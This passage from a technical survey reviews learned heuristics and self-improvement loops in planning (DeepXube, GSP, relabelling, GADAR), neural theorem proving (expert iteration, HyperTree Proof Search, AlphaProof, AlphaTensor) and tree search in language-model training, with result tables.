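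The package also offers a simpler training method that uses the length of the random walk as the target. This target is often too high because scrambles contain wasted moves, but the program can produce it without evaluating a network. Agostinelli notes that this method has worked well for puzzles such as the Rubik's cube when combined with beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the best states at each step.

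DeepXube's reliance on random walks remains a weak point. In problems where most walks run into dead ends, Agostinelli expects them to explore too little, and suggests rewarding the program for reaching unfamiliar states. DeepXube also needs the rules in advance. Agostinelli leaves learning them from observed moves, as MuZero did for games, to future work.

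## Planners that generalize to larger problems, 2011 to 2026

DeepCubeA needed a new network for each puzzle and each puzzle size. Planning researchers want programs that generalize across sizes, because one set of rules usually covers problems of any size. A program that has learned to stack 20 blocks should be able to stack 200. The first learned heuristics for planning worked for only one problem at a time. By 2026, a program called GSP, described in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026), could solve problems with up to 488 blocks without searching, after training on at most 29.

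### Domains and instances

In classical planning, the program knows the initial state, and every action has a predictable result. The task is to find a plan, a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time onto the table or onto other blocks.

A planner describes a state as a set of true facts. Each fact applies a predicate, such as "on" or "clear", to one or more objects. If b3 stands on b2, and b2 stands on b1, which stands on the table, the state is

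on(b3, b2), on(b2, b1), ontable(b1), clear(b3)

where "clear" means that nothing is on top of the block. An action schema is a rule with blanks for the objects. The schema unstack(x, y) requires an empty hand, x on y, and x clear. It deletes the facts that x is on y and that x is clear, and adds the facts that the hand is holding x and that y is clear. Only b3 can be unstacked in this state. If the goal is on(b1, b2), the shortest plan has six actions: unstack b3 and put it down, unstack b2 and put it down, then pick up b1 and stack it on b2.

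The predicates and action schemas make up the domain. An instance adds the objects, the initial state and the goal. LAMA, a planner that Richter and Westphal published in 2010, accepts any domain written this way and needs no training. It calculates its heuristics from the action schemas. One of these, the FF heuristic, estimates how long a plan would be if actions never deleted any facts.

### From a fixed input to a graph

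An ordinary neural network has one input for every possible fact. With n blocks there are n(n − 1) possible facts of the form on(x, y), and n each for "ontable", "clear" and "holding", for a total of n² + 2n. That is 15 facts for three blocks, 899 for 29 and 239,120 for 488, so a network built for 29 blocks has too few inputs for 488. It also has to learn about each block separately, because on(b3, b2) and on(b7, b5) are different inputs with different weights.

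GSP uses a version of the relational graph neural network, which has one small network for each predicate and reuses it for every fact with that predicate.

1. Every object starts with the same list of 32 numbers, all zero.
2. For each fact, the predicate's network reads the lists of the objects involved and computes a message for each of them. The network for "on" computes different messages for the upper and the lower block.
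3. Each object combines its messages, roughly by taking the largest value in each place, and updates its list.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat a fixed number of times.

After one round, b1's list can reflect that a block is on top of b1, and after two rounds, that another block is on top of that one. A problem with more blocks requires more messages but no new weights. The network also takes the facts in the goal as input. It treats each possible action as an extra object, linked to the blocks the action would move, so a single pass gives a value for every action.

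In this design, information moves only one fact further in each round, so it may not get across a large instance. The network also cannot distinguish some states that differ. For example, whether six objects form one ring of six or two rings of three, every object has two neighbours, so all the messages are the same.

### One network for each problem

By 2011, Jabbari Arfaee and colleagues had extended their Bootstrap process from puzzles to planning. *Creating Heuristics by Machine Learning* (Holte 2013), a lecture by one of the designers of the process, presents it as the answer to an apparent paradox. A planner that already solves hard problems has little to gain from learning, while one that doesn't can learn only from easy problems, which seem unlikely to help it solve hard ones. Bootstrap gets round this by raising the difficulty gradually, but this is slow. Training took 11 days for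 Blocksworld with 20 blocks. After that, it solved a problem in 23 seconds on average, with plans about 9 per cent longer than necessary.

Another approach was to learn from a planner that could already solve the problems. In *Neural Network Heuristics for Classical Planning* (2020), Ferber, Helmert and Hoffmann worked on one instance at a time and reached new states by random walks of 200 steps. A conventional search with the FF heuristic found a plan from each state, and the network learned to predict how many actions remained at points along these plans. Generating the data took up to 400 hours of processor time per instance.

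In seven domains, the learned heuristics solved 92.2 per cent of the test problems, compared with 91.6 per cent for the search that produced their training data and 99.2 per cent for LAMA. They needed fewer expansions than that training search in six of the seven domains, but evaluating the network was slow. Learning worked badly in three other domains. The training search's plans for sliding-tile puzzles were so roundabout that some training states were labelled as 2,500 or more moves from the goal, and the network solved none of the test problems.

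These networks could handle new initial states, but not different objects or a different goal, and training them required a teacher that could already solve the instance. Ferber and his co-authors called generalization to whole domains the "grand challenge".

### Bootstrapped heuristics

The same group next trained without a teacher. In *Neural Network Heuristic Functions for Classical Planning*, Ferber, Geißer and colleagues (2022) generated training states by walking backwards from the goal, as the Bootstrap process did. This is more complicated in planning because a goal such as on(b1, b2) does not specify where the other blocks are, so the program has to fill in the missing facts at random while avoiding known contradictions.

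A greedy best-first search with the current heuristic then has ten seconds to solve each state, and the lengths of its plans become the training targets. At first, the walks have at most five steps, and the program doubles this limit whenever the search solves more than 95 per cent of the states.

Ferber and colleagues also tried two other targets: a value computed from two steps of look-ahead, much as in DeepCubeA, and the number of states the search expanded, which the heuristic is meant to reduce. Although the second target depends on the heuristic being trained, they proved that with an exact table and unlimited search it converges to the true distance. Once the states n steps from the goal have correct values, a search from a state one step further away can follow those values straight to the goal, so it expands exactly one state per step.

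The next table compares plan-length targets with the teacher-trained heuristic and with STRIPS-HGN, a graph-based heuristic that uses one network for a whole domain. It gives the share of test states solved on moderately sized instances.

| Domain | Bootstrapped | Trained by a teacher | STRIPS-HGN | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 18% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Grid | 100% | 93% | 0% | 100% |
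| Rovers | 48% | 26% | 14% | 100% |
| Sliding tiles | 28% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Storage | 89% | 24% | 0% | 38% |
| VisitAll | 55% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Each learned heuristic did well in some domains and failed in others, and Storage was the only domain where any of them beat LAMA. The bootstrapped heuristic solved none of the harder Blocksworld problems.

Training was also unreliable. In an earlier version of the work, *Reinforcement Learning for Planning Heuristics*, Ferber, Helmert and Hoffmann trained five networks for the same warehouse problem and tested each on ten states. One network solved nine, another solved seven, and the other three solved none. The 2022 version therefore tested each network on ten extra states and retrained it if it solved fewer than eight. Even without retraining, a network took 28 hours to train on four processor cores and worked only for the instance it was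 trained for.

STRIPS-HGN avoided that limitation but often ran out of memory or time because its graphs became too large. *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models* (2026) describes what followed. A graph network called GOOSE clearly outperformed STRIPS-HGN in 2023, and a year later its developers found that simple regression on graph features could match such networks with far less computation. But these heuristics learned from problems that another planner had solved, so they didn't produce harder training data as they improved.

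### Relabelled goals

In *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025) trained a relational network without a teacher. Their program acts in a problem instance for up to 100 steps, usually without reaching the goal. Like DeepXube, it then uses hindsight experience replay, which replaces the goal with something the attempt did achieve.

Suppose the goal is a tower with b1 on b2, b2 on b3 and b3 on b4. The replacement goal can take three forms.

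- **State relabelling** uses the entire final state, including facts that have nothing to do with the tower.
- **Propositional relabelling** uses the largest part of the original goal that is true at the end, such as on(b2, b3).
- **Lifted relabelling** accepts the same pattern with any objects. If the program happened to put b7 on b5, the new goal is on(b7, b5).

The program picks the largest part of the goal it can, so as it improves, the goals grow and training automatically gets harder. Ståhlberg and Geffner trained on towers of up to 14 blocks and tested on 20 to 50. At every step, the program took the highest-valued action that didn't lead to a state it had already visited. Across all domains, propositional relabelling solved 82 per cent of the tests, lifted relabelling 79 per cent and state relabelling 51 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for LAMA. In Blocksworld, the learned plans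 were less than half as long as LAMA's.

Propositional relabelling does not help when the goal is a single fact, because that goal cannot be divided into smaller ones. In a maze, it produced no successful examples in 120 hours, while a planner trained with lifted relabelling learned to solve every test.

All three versions still depended on finding something useful by chance. In Delivery, a truck that carries one package at a time has to bring several to the same place. Random actions sometimes deliver one package but almost never two, and the best version solved 12 per cent of the tests. Relabelling also hides dead ends, states from which the goal can't be reached. In Childsnack, the program may use up the gluten-free ingredients before it has fed the children who need them. It has fed some of the children by then, so relabelling counts the attempt as a success.

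### How GSP searches

GSP uses the same kind of network as Ståhlberg and Geffner but replaces step-by-step exploration with weighted A*. This search can return to any earlier state, so it can recover from a wrong move.

The network estimates Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s. Each action costs 1, so values are negative, and a perfect estimate of −6 means that the goal is six actions away. The search keeps a list of state-action pairs and expands the one with the highest value of

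f(s,a) = g(s) + wQ(s,a)

where g(s) is minus the number of actions taken to reach s, and w is 2. Suppose the search has taken two steps to a state with two possible actions, worth −6 and −8. Their scores are −2 − 12 = −14 and −2 − 16 = −18, so it tries the first. Because one pass of the network values all the actions in a state, the search doesn't need to generate a successor until it chooses the action that leads there. This matters in instances with thousands of possible actions.

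### What GSP trains on

The program stores every pair it expands. For most of them, the training target is

ŷ = −1 + max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

where s′ is the state that the action leads to. This is ordinary Q-learning, a one-step target made of the program's own estimates. The search adds two kinds of outside information.

When the program finds a plan, it works backward through it and records how many actions were left from each pair. If five were left, the true value is at least −5, because a plan of that length exists and there may be a shorter one. The target becomes the larger of this bound and ŷ, so the bound corrects only values that are too low. If the network's estimates give ŷ = −8, the program trains on −5. If they give −4, it keeps −4, which may reflect a shorter route or may be too optimistic.

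When an action leads to a state with no possible actions, the program trains that state-action pair towards a fixed penalty. This restores some of the training signal about dead ends that relabelling had removed, but only for states where no actions remain. In Sokoban, a box stuck in a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, but the player can usually still move, so the penalty doesn't apply.

The program also chooses which instance to search next. It sorts the instances into those it hasn't solved, those it solves with some wasted expansions, and those it solves without expanding anything off the plan. It picks most often from the second group, where it has found a plan but can still learn to search better, and least often from the unsolved instances.

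Aichmüller and colleagues removed each of these parts in turn and trained five networks for each version. The table gives the average share of test instances solved without search.

| Version | Ten domains | Spanner | Ferry | Miconic | Childsnack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 59% | 97% | 92% | 96% | 33% |
| No dead-end penalty | 58% | 72% | 83% | 84% | 53% |
| No lower bounds | 50% | 36% | 72% | 74% | 44% |
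| No grouping of instances | 54% | 55% | 89% | 95% | 33% |

The lower bounds mattered most, as one would expect, since they tie values to real plans. The dead-end penalty made little difference on average, probably because few of these domains have dead ends. The program did better without the penalty in Childsnack, which does have dead ends, but this may be chance because results varied a lot between training runs.

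### Results on large instances

The main test used ten domains from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. GSP trained for 12 hours on 70 small instances of each domain and then attempted 90 larger ones. In Blocksworld, the largest training instance had 29 blocks and a 102-step example solution, while the largest test instance had 488 blocks and a 1,786-step example solution.

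| Domain and task | GSP, no search | GSP, weighted A* | Lifted relabelling | LAMA | AlphaZero-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 100% | 79% | 98% | 61% | 31% |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 41% | 29% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Ferry: ship cars between ports | 87% | 77% | 100% | 78% | 19% |
| Floortile: paint a floor | 20% | 28% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| Miconic: run a lift | 100% | 98% | 90% | 100% | 28% |
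| Rovers: collect data on a planet | 24% | 11% | 32% | 79% | 0% |
| Satellite: take images from orbit | 61% | 33% | 56% | 100% | 0% |
| Sokoban: push boxes | 14% | 32% | 8% | 44% | 0% |
| Spanner: collect spanners, tighten nuts | 100% | 27% | 97% | 33% | 73% |
| Transport: deliver packages | 73% | 57% | 96% | 77% | 0% |

Without search, GSP solved every Blocksworld, Miconic and Spanner instance, but its average over the ten domains was 62 per cent, the same as lifted relabelling and slightly less than LAMA. Best-first search during training therefore brought no overall gain on this benchmark over relabelling with a similar network. It helped where partial success is rare or misleading. In Delivery, GSP solved 93 per cent of the tests and lifted relabelling solved 12 per cent, though Aichmüller and colleagues used some extra test instances to select the network there. Distincter, a learned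 planner that prunes symmetric states and learns from optimal solutions, averages about 66 per cent over the ten domains by its published results.

The clearest failures are in Rovers and Satellite. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute them to states that a relational graph network cannot distinguish, a limit that also affects the other learned planners. LAMA uses the action schemas directly and does not have this problem.

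Spanner is difficult for a different reason. The simple strategy of picking up every spanner works for any number of nuts but wastes steps, whereas GSP's targets push the network towards the shortest plan. Training never stabilized, although the selected network solved every test.

The main table gives the results of one network for each domain, chosen from five runs by its performance on 30 validation instances. Over all five runs, the average for Blocksworld was 83 per cent with a standard deviation of 24 points, so the unreliability that Ferber and colleagues found remains. The validation test also doesn't always pick the best network. In Transport, the chosen network solved 73 per cent, while the average of the five was 85.

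### Results on puzzles

In puzzles of fixed size, search corrected most of the guide's errors. Aichmüller and colleagues used the three types of puzzle on which Orseau and Lelis had compared their searches. On 10 by 10 Sokoban, GSP solved 681 of 1,000 test puzzles without search, compared with 309 for lifted relabelling. With weighted A*, GSP solved all 1,000 using an average of 207 expansions, whereas DeepCubeA had needed 1,050.

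PHS* had needed about 1,520 expansions, but it expanded 32 states at a time, which inflates the count. GSP needed 972 when it also expanded 32 at a time. GSP's network was also slow, so GSP took 22 seconds per puzzle with 207 expansions, while PHS* took 11 seconds with seven times as many.

GSP also solved every test puzzle from The Witness, but it solved none of the 24-puzzles, even in training. Each search stopped after 60 seconds, the network was uninformed at the start, and none of the puzzles was easy. Orseau and Lelis's successful programs increased their search limit after failures and used much faster networks. GSP still stored the pairs from its failed searches, but because it had found no plans, every target came from its own guesses.

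PushWorld is similar to Sokoban but harder, and its boxes have irregular shapes. GSP with weighted A* solved all 200 tests at the level it had trained on, while two standard reinforcement learning programs solved 20 and 11. At the next level, which has larger shapes and longer plans, GSP with weighted A* solved 48 of 63 tests. LAMA solved 60 of them, with about 30 times as many expansions but in much less time.

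### Why search made some results worse

In eight of the ten competition domains, GSP solved fewer instances with weighted A* than without it, although looking ahead had improved nearly every guide since Samuel's. In Spanner, the share solved fell from 100 to 27 per cent. Part of the cause is the number of possible actions. The largest Childsnack test starts with more than 46 million, and a search that keeps alternatives open has to handle many of them. GSP's searches were limited to 10,000 expansions or one hour, and those that failed usually ran out of time.

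Aichmüller and colleagues also found that the guide was better at ranking the actions within a state than at comparing states. Suppose the correct values of two actions at the start are −10 and −12, and the network estimates −14 and −15. Both estimates are wrong, but their order is right, so a program that doesn't search takes the better action. In the next state, the best action is worth −9, but the network estimates −17. The program will still choose correctly if the network ranks the actions in that state in the right order.

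Weighted A* scores that action −1 − 34 = −35 and the one it passed over 0 − 30 = −30, so it goes back and tries the worse action. In a large instance, it may do this thousands of times.

Tesauro had noticed the same thing in backgammon, where his network's errors on similar positions largely cancelled out. GSP's design strengthens the effect. The network values all of a state's actions in one pass and can compare them directly, but nothing encourages consistent values across different states. On the training instances, the values became consistent enough that the search hardly left the plan. On larger instances, this consistency deteriorated sooner than the ranking of actions did. The puzzle results fit this account, since search helped a great deal in Sokoban, where the test puzzles were the same size as the training puzzles.

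Other researchers had already questioned whether a heuristic should estimate distances. *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* (2023) points out that even the exact distance to the goal doesn't guarantee the fewest expansions, and reports that training on the order of states worked better in all eight problems tested. *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) gives one reason. A heuristic can learn the exact distance for every state on a plan and still rate a neighbouring state off the plan as closer to the goal, because it never trained on that neighbour. Training on order includes these neighbours and requires them to score worse. But a best-first search needs the correct order across all the states waiting to be expanded, and ranking only the actions within each state doesn't ensure this.

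Search did help a robot arm guided by a similar loop. Swoboda and Geffner (2026), in *REAP*, trained a relational network to rearrange objects on a crowded table. The planning domain ignores most of the geometry, so a motion planner has to check whether the arm can carry out each action, and typically about 80 per cent of the actions that look possible fail the check. The program penalizes failed actions during training, and the network learns to avoid them. In the main test, it solved 89.5 per cent of the problems by following its best action and 95.9 per cent with greedy best-first search. The searches seldom strayed far from the plan, so they mostly corrected an occasional bad choice. Greedy best-first search needed about 17 motion checks per solved problem with the network, compared with 179 with the FF heuristic.

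### The AlphaZero comparison

Aichmüller and colleagues also trained an AlphaZero-style program with the same network design. Its value function learned to predict how many steps an attempt would take, instead of a win or a loss. The program solved no tests in six of the ten domains and did well only in Spanner (last column of the competition table). Many runs had already failed to generalize to the validation instances during training.

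They conclude that Monte Carlo tree search is a poor way to learn general policies for planning. It commits to one action after another from the current state, and when the goal is far away, most of its simulations end without reaching any reward. But they acknowledge that AlphaZero's method might do better with more simulations per move, a faster implementation and recent improvements. The two programs also differed in more than their search, because GSP had lower bounds and dead-end penalties. The result is therefore weak evidence about tree search in general, though it agrees with what Orseau and Lelis found in puzzles.

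### From larger problems to new domains

GSP still needs a new network for every domain, because each predicate has its own weights. A network trained on Blocksworld has no weights for "at" or "in", so it can't run on a transport problem. *GADAR* (Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli, 2026) removes this limit by describing predicates and schemas in terms of their roles instead of their names. Picking up a ball and dropping it in another room has the same structure as letting a passenger board a lift and get out on another floor, because the first action in each pair produces a fact that the second requires. The network receives these relationships as part of its input.

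GADAR also learns to rank actions instead of estimating distances, because a distance that is long in one domain may be short in another. A single network trained on seven domains solved 58.3 per cent of their test instances, almost as many as separate networks for each domain. On a domain left out of training, it solved 22.6 per cent of instances on average without search, compared with 3.3 per cent for random actions.

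The results ranged from 4 to 68 per cent, with the highest on VisitAll, where the task is to visit every cell of a grid. One of the difficult domains was Logistics, where trucks drive within cities and aeroplanes fly between them. The action schemas for driving and flying have nearly the same structure, so a network that ignores names may not be able to tell them apart. GADAR learned from plans that a conventional planner had found for small instances, so it was not trained in a loop on the results of its own searches.

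## Proofs, algorithms and language models, 2020 to 2026

A formal proof resembles a plan in which the initial state is a statement to prove, each action is a proof step, and the goal is a state with nothing left to prove. Proof assistants such as Lean, a programming language for mathematics, check every step by fixed rules, which gives the loop an outside signal about as dependable as the rules of chess. Since 2020, researchers have used this signal to train language models to prove theorems, and have tried to extend the loop to reasoning that is harder to check.

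### Proof steps as moves

Suppose we want to prove in Lean that if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. A command called a tactic starts a proof by induction on k, and Lean replaces the statement with two subgoals, the case k = 0 and the step from k to k + 1. The first subgoal reduces to the assumption n ≤ m, so one more tactic finishes it. In the second, a tactic applies a library theorem to remove the extra 1 from both sides, and another finishes the proof.

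A proof that Lean accepts can be trusted however clumsily the program found it, unlike the result of a game between weak players. But a failed search does not show whether the statement is false or the program missed the proof.

*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways in which proof differs from games. First, a move in a proof, called a tactic, can contain any mathematical expression, so a network can't have one output for each possible move. OpenAI's prover GPT-f, introduced in 2020, dealt with this by having a language model write candidate tactics. Second, a prover, like a puzzle solver, has no opponent to keep the problems close to its level.

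### Expert iteration on a supply of statements

Polu and colleagues replaced self-play with a large collection of statements of varied difficulty, most of which did not need to come with proofs. The program proved the easier statements first and learned from those proofs, as in the Bootstrap process for puzzles.

1. The program runs a best-first search on each statement, with up to 512 expansions and eight sampled tactics for each.
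2. From the successful searches, it stores the proof steps and the length of the shortest known proof of every goal it proved on the way. Goals that it visited but didn't prove count as infinitely far from a proof.
3. It retrains the original model on human proofs and on everything it has found so far.
4. It searches again with the new model.

The model learns to predict both tactics and proof lengths, and the search first expands the goals with the shortest predicted proofs. Some of the "infinite" labels are wrong, since the search may not have explored an easy goal enough to prove it.

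The program then went through eight more rounds on about 25,000 theorems from Lean's mathematical library. The share of other library theorems that it proved in a single attempt rose from 56.3 to 62.6 per cent, and each doubling of the number of rounds added about the same amount. When Polu and colleagues used the same amount of computation to run more searches with an unchanged model, it proved far fewer theorems.

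### Backing up several subgoals

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) adapted Monte Carlo tree search to proofs, in which one tactic can create several subgoals that must all be proved. A chess search can instead concentrate on the opponent's strongest reply, because the opponent makes only one. Each simulation chooses a tactic for the theorem, then one for every resulting subgoal, and continues until it has a partial proof with unexplored goals at its edges. The program then expands all of those goals.

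A goal's value is its estimated chance of being provable, and a tactic's value in one simulation is the product of its subgoals' values. If a tactic creates subgoals with values of 1, 0.5 and 0.4, its value is 0.2. The search then averages these values over simulations, as in ordinary MCTS. The product treats the subgoals as independent, which they often aren't. If two subgoals each have a value of 0.5 because both depend on the same uncertain lemma, the chance of proving both is 0.5, but the product is 0.25.

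The value function's target is 1 for a proved goal and 0 for a goal where every tactic failed. For other goals that the search visited often enough, the target is the search's own estimate, a form of bootstrapping. For the policy, Lample and colleagues compared several kinds of target in Metamath, a proof language whose only rule is substitution, and in Equations, their own environment for proving identities such as those for cosh(3x).

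| What the policy learns from | Metamath | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| Search preferences at all well-visited goals, as in AlphaZero | 51.6% | 37.5% |
| Every proof found of the original theorem | 57.4% | 37.5% |
| Shortest proof of the original theorem | 68.6% | 71.3% |
| Shortest proof of every goal proved | 65.0% | 78.1% |

Training targets like AlphaZero's did worst. A likely reason is that a proof search spends much of its time on goals it never proves, where its rankings of possible steps are only estimates. The percentages are for theorems whose statements the program had trained on. For Metamath theorems it had not trained on, the range was much narrower, from 54.4 to 58.8 per cent.

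In the main Metamath run, training on search results raised the share of unseen theorems proved within 32 attempts from 61.2 to 72.4 per cent. On miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, the Lean version proved 41.0 per cent of the test problems within 64 attempts, compared with 36.6 per cent for Polu's program.

### AlphaProof

In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (*Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics*). Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described AlphaProof's method in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in November 2025.

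A language model with about 3 billion parameters guides AlphaProof's search. It takes the current Lean goals as input, proposes tactics and estimates a value. The search follows AlphaZero's, with two main changes. It samples more tactics for a goal as it returns to that goal, and it handles subgoals differently from Lample's program. Each tactic subtracts 1 from the value, so a goal's value is minus the estimated number of tactics remaining on the longest branch of its proof. If a tactic creates subgoals that need 3 and 7 more tactics, their combined value is −7, and including the tactic that created them makes it −8. The search therefore concentrates on the hardest subgoal, where a proof is most likely to fail.

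AlphaProof's model first trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 tactics from human Lean proofs. For the main loop, DeepMind needed far more problems than anyone had written in Lean, so a second language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still practise on them because they were precise statements. Some were also false, so AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, and trained on both kinds of success.

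AlphaProof runs a new training loop on each of the hardest problems. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps, some of which AlphaProof can prove from the start. AlphaProof tries to prove the variants along with the original, trains on whatever it proves and tries again.

At the Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest of the six, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither program solved the two in combinatorics. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof trained for two to three days on variants of each problem it solved, while contestants had nine hours for all six.

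On a larger set of past Olympiad problems, AlphaProof proved about 33 per cent with two minutes of TPU time per problem and 44 per cent with twelve hours. With 500 days of TPU time per problem, most of it for training on variants, it proved 58 per cent. Training therefore still helped with problems that a long search had not solved, but the 500-day runs used a thousand times as much computation as the twelve-hour runs.

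### AlphaTensor

DeepMind had already applied AlphaZero to finding algorithms. AlphaTensor, which Fawzi, Balog and colleagues introduced in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022), treats the search for a matrix multiplication method as a one-player game. The state is a three-dimensional array that describes which products remain to be computed, each move subtracts a piece that corresponds to one multiplication, and the goal is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. The program also trained on arrays that DeepMind had built by adding random pieces together, much as DeepCubeA trained on scrambled cubes. For 4 by 4 matrices, AlphaTensor found a method that uses 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method, but the new method works only modulo 2. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer improved AlphaTensor's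 5 by 5 method from 96 multiplications to 95, also modulo 2. In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a 4 by 4 method with 48 multiplications that works for complex numbers. AlphaEvolve has a language model rewrite programs, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. To find this method, it did not use AlphaZero's tree search or retrain the language model on what it found.

### Steps or whole attempts

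Many recent provers write a complete proof, submit it to Lean and start again if it fails, rather than searching a tree of tactics. Repeated attempts also give the model better training data than its typical output. A model that proves a theorem in 10 per cent of its attempts has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in 32, and training on that success makes the next one more likely.

Generating whole proofs in one attempt becomes inefficient when proofs are long. If a proof needs 20 steps and the model gets each right 80 per cent of the time, only about one attempt in 87 succeeds. A search that could detect each wrong step immediately would need only 25 steps on average. Lean rejects invalid steps immediately but accepts valid steps that lead nowhere, so the real advantage is smaller.

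DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover write whole proofs, while AlphaProof and BFS-Prover-V2 search step by step. In *OptProver*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) describe a step-by-step prover of the same name, which they built by training BFS-Prover-V2 further on optimization theory. They tested all of these models except AlphaProof on 400 university-level optimization problems. None of the whole-proof models solved more than 20 per cent in 256 attempts. BFS-Prover-V2 solved 32 per cent in 32 searches before any training on optimization, but each search uses the model many times, so the amounts of computation are not equal.

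Two rounds of expert iteration raised that figure to 50 per cent. The first round produced the largest gain, and later rounds added less and less. Li and colleagues think that the first round fixes the easier problems and leaves those with long proofs, where there is little room for error. They then reached 55.25 per cent by also using the branches that failed. At each step of a successful proof, they trained the model to prefer the tactic that worked over alternatives that Lean had rejected or that had used up the search budget. An example of the second kind is splitting a sum that is never negative into two parts, one of which can be negative. Lean accepts the step, but no proof can follow.

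BFS-Prover-V2 also did better when trained on its own proofs than on proofs written by people. When Li and colleagues trained it directly on textbook proofs translated into Lean, it solved fewer problems than before. It picked up the textbooks' style of tactic, which was valid but often didn't help its search.

Other provers combine the two approaches. *Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) searches a tree in which each node is a complete failed proof with Lean's error message. The program either writes a new proof or repairs an old one, whichever a learned value function rates as more promising. The model learns to repair proofs by expert iteration on its successful repairs.

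*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) gives the clearest comparison because it keeps the prover fixed and changes only how its attempts are used. Its tree search explores proof plans in ordinary language and tests each plan by having the prover write complete proofs. With Goedel-Prover-V2 and 32 attempts per problem, tree search solved 26 of 659 university competition problems, compared with 18 for independent attempts. With 128 attempts, the figures were 36 and 22. On the easier miniF2F, tree search gained less than two percentage points. These attempt counts exclude the computation used to propose and judge plans.

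### Tree search in language-model training

Language models also solve problems in ordinary language, where a program can often check the final answer but not the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, lists MCTS among the unsuccessful attempts. The researchers had the model divide its answers into steps, searched over those steps guided by a value model, and trained both models on the results.

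They give two reasons for the failure. First, a text has vastly more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, so they limited how many the search could try at each step, which tended to trap it in poor solutions. Second, the search depended on the value model at every step, and they found it hard to train one that could judge a half-finished argument. Search with an already trained value model could improve answers, but the loop didn't keep improving the models.

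DeepSeek instead had its model generate several complete answers to each question, checked them by simple rules, and trained it to make the better ones more probable. One version, trained this way without human examples of reasoning, raised its score from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on a mathematics competition for American high-school students.

*rStar-Math* (2025), by Guan, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft, reported success with MCTS in the same month. Their program writes each step of a solution both in words and as Python code, and discards steps whose code doesn't run. The search then scores each step by how often solutions containing it reach the right answer. A step with 6 correct solutions and 2 wrong ones scores higher than one with 2 correct and 6 wrong. The researchers trained the judge only to rank high-scoring steps above low-scoring ones, not to predict the noisy scores exactly.

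After four rounds on 747,000 problems, rStar-Math's 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.0 per cent on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, up from 58.8. Without search, the trained model scored about 78 per cent. A much larger model produced the solutions for the first round. These results don't contradict DeepSeek's report, because DeepSeek was training a far larger model on a wider range of tasks, while rStar-Math used small models, mathematical problems with known answers, and code to filter out bad steps.

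A language model can also learn from search that it takes no part in. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained MuZero-style programs by self-play on four small board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. For each selected position, the game program ran 50 simulations. A converter then turned the program's preferred move, a strong alternative and a likely reply into a short written explanation, which was checked against the rules.

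The language model is given only the position and writes its own answer. A frozen copy of the model, which is also given the explanation, assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the language model learns to match those probabilities. It therefore learns from its own answers, including its mistakes, much as the Atari networks of 2014 learned in situations they had reached themselves. Molfetta and colleagues ran a control in which the explanations came from a simple rule-based player without search. The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks and the win rate in 15 unfamiliar games.

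| Model | Maths: before | Rule-based | Search | Games: before | Rule-based | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 | 15% | 35% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 | 45% | 45% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 54% | 56% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 | 45% | 50% | 50% |

In three of the four cases, search helped with games more than the rule-based player did, but it contributed less to the gains in mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions, improved by 12.5 points, but 9.8 of those came from the rule-based player. The other models improved by about three points or not at all. Much of the large gain may therefore come from practice in working through a problem and giving an answer in the required form. The language model never improves the search, so Molfetta and colleagues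 have built one pass of the loop rather than a repeating one.

### What the theories assume and prove

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analyse the simplest version of the loop, in which a model answers questions, a checker discards the wrong answers and the model trains on the rest. They assume that the checker is always right, that the model comes from a finite set containing at least one model that fits the accepted answers, and that the model's chance of success on nearly every question is at least a fixed fraction of its average.

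If the model now answers a share x of questions correctly, the theory guarantees that after the next round it will, with high probability, answer at least about

1 − γ − k/√x

where γ is the share of exceptional questions and k falls as the number of questions grows. (The full formula also has a small correction for chance.) The term k/√x contains the feedback. A better model gets more answers accepted, so it has more to train on.

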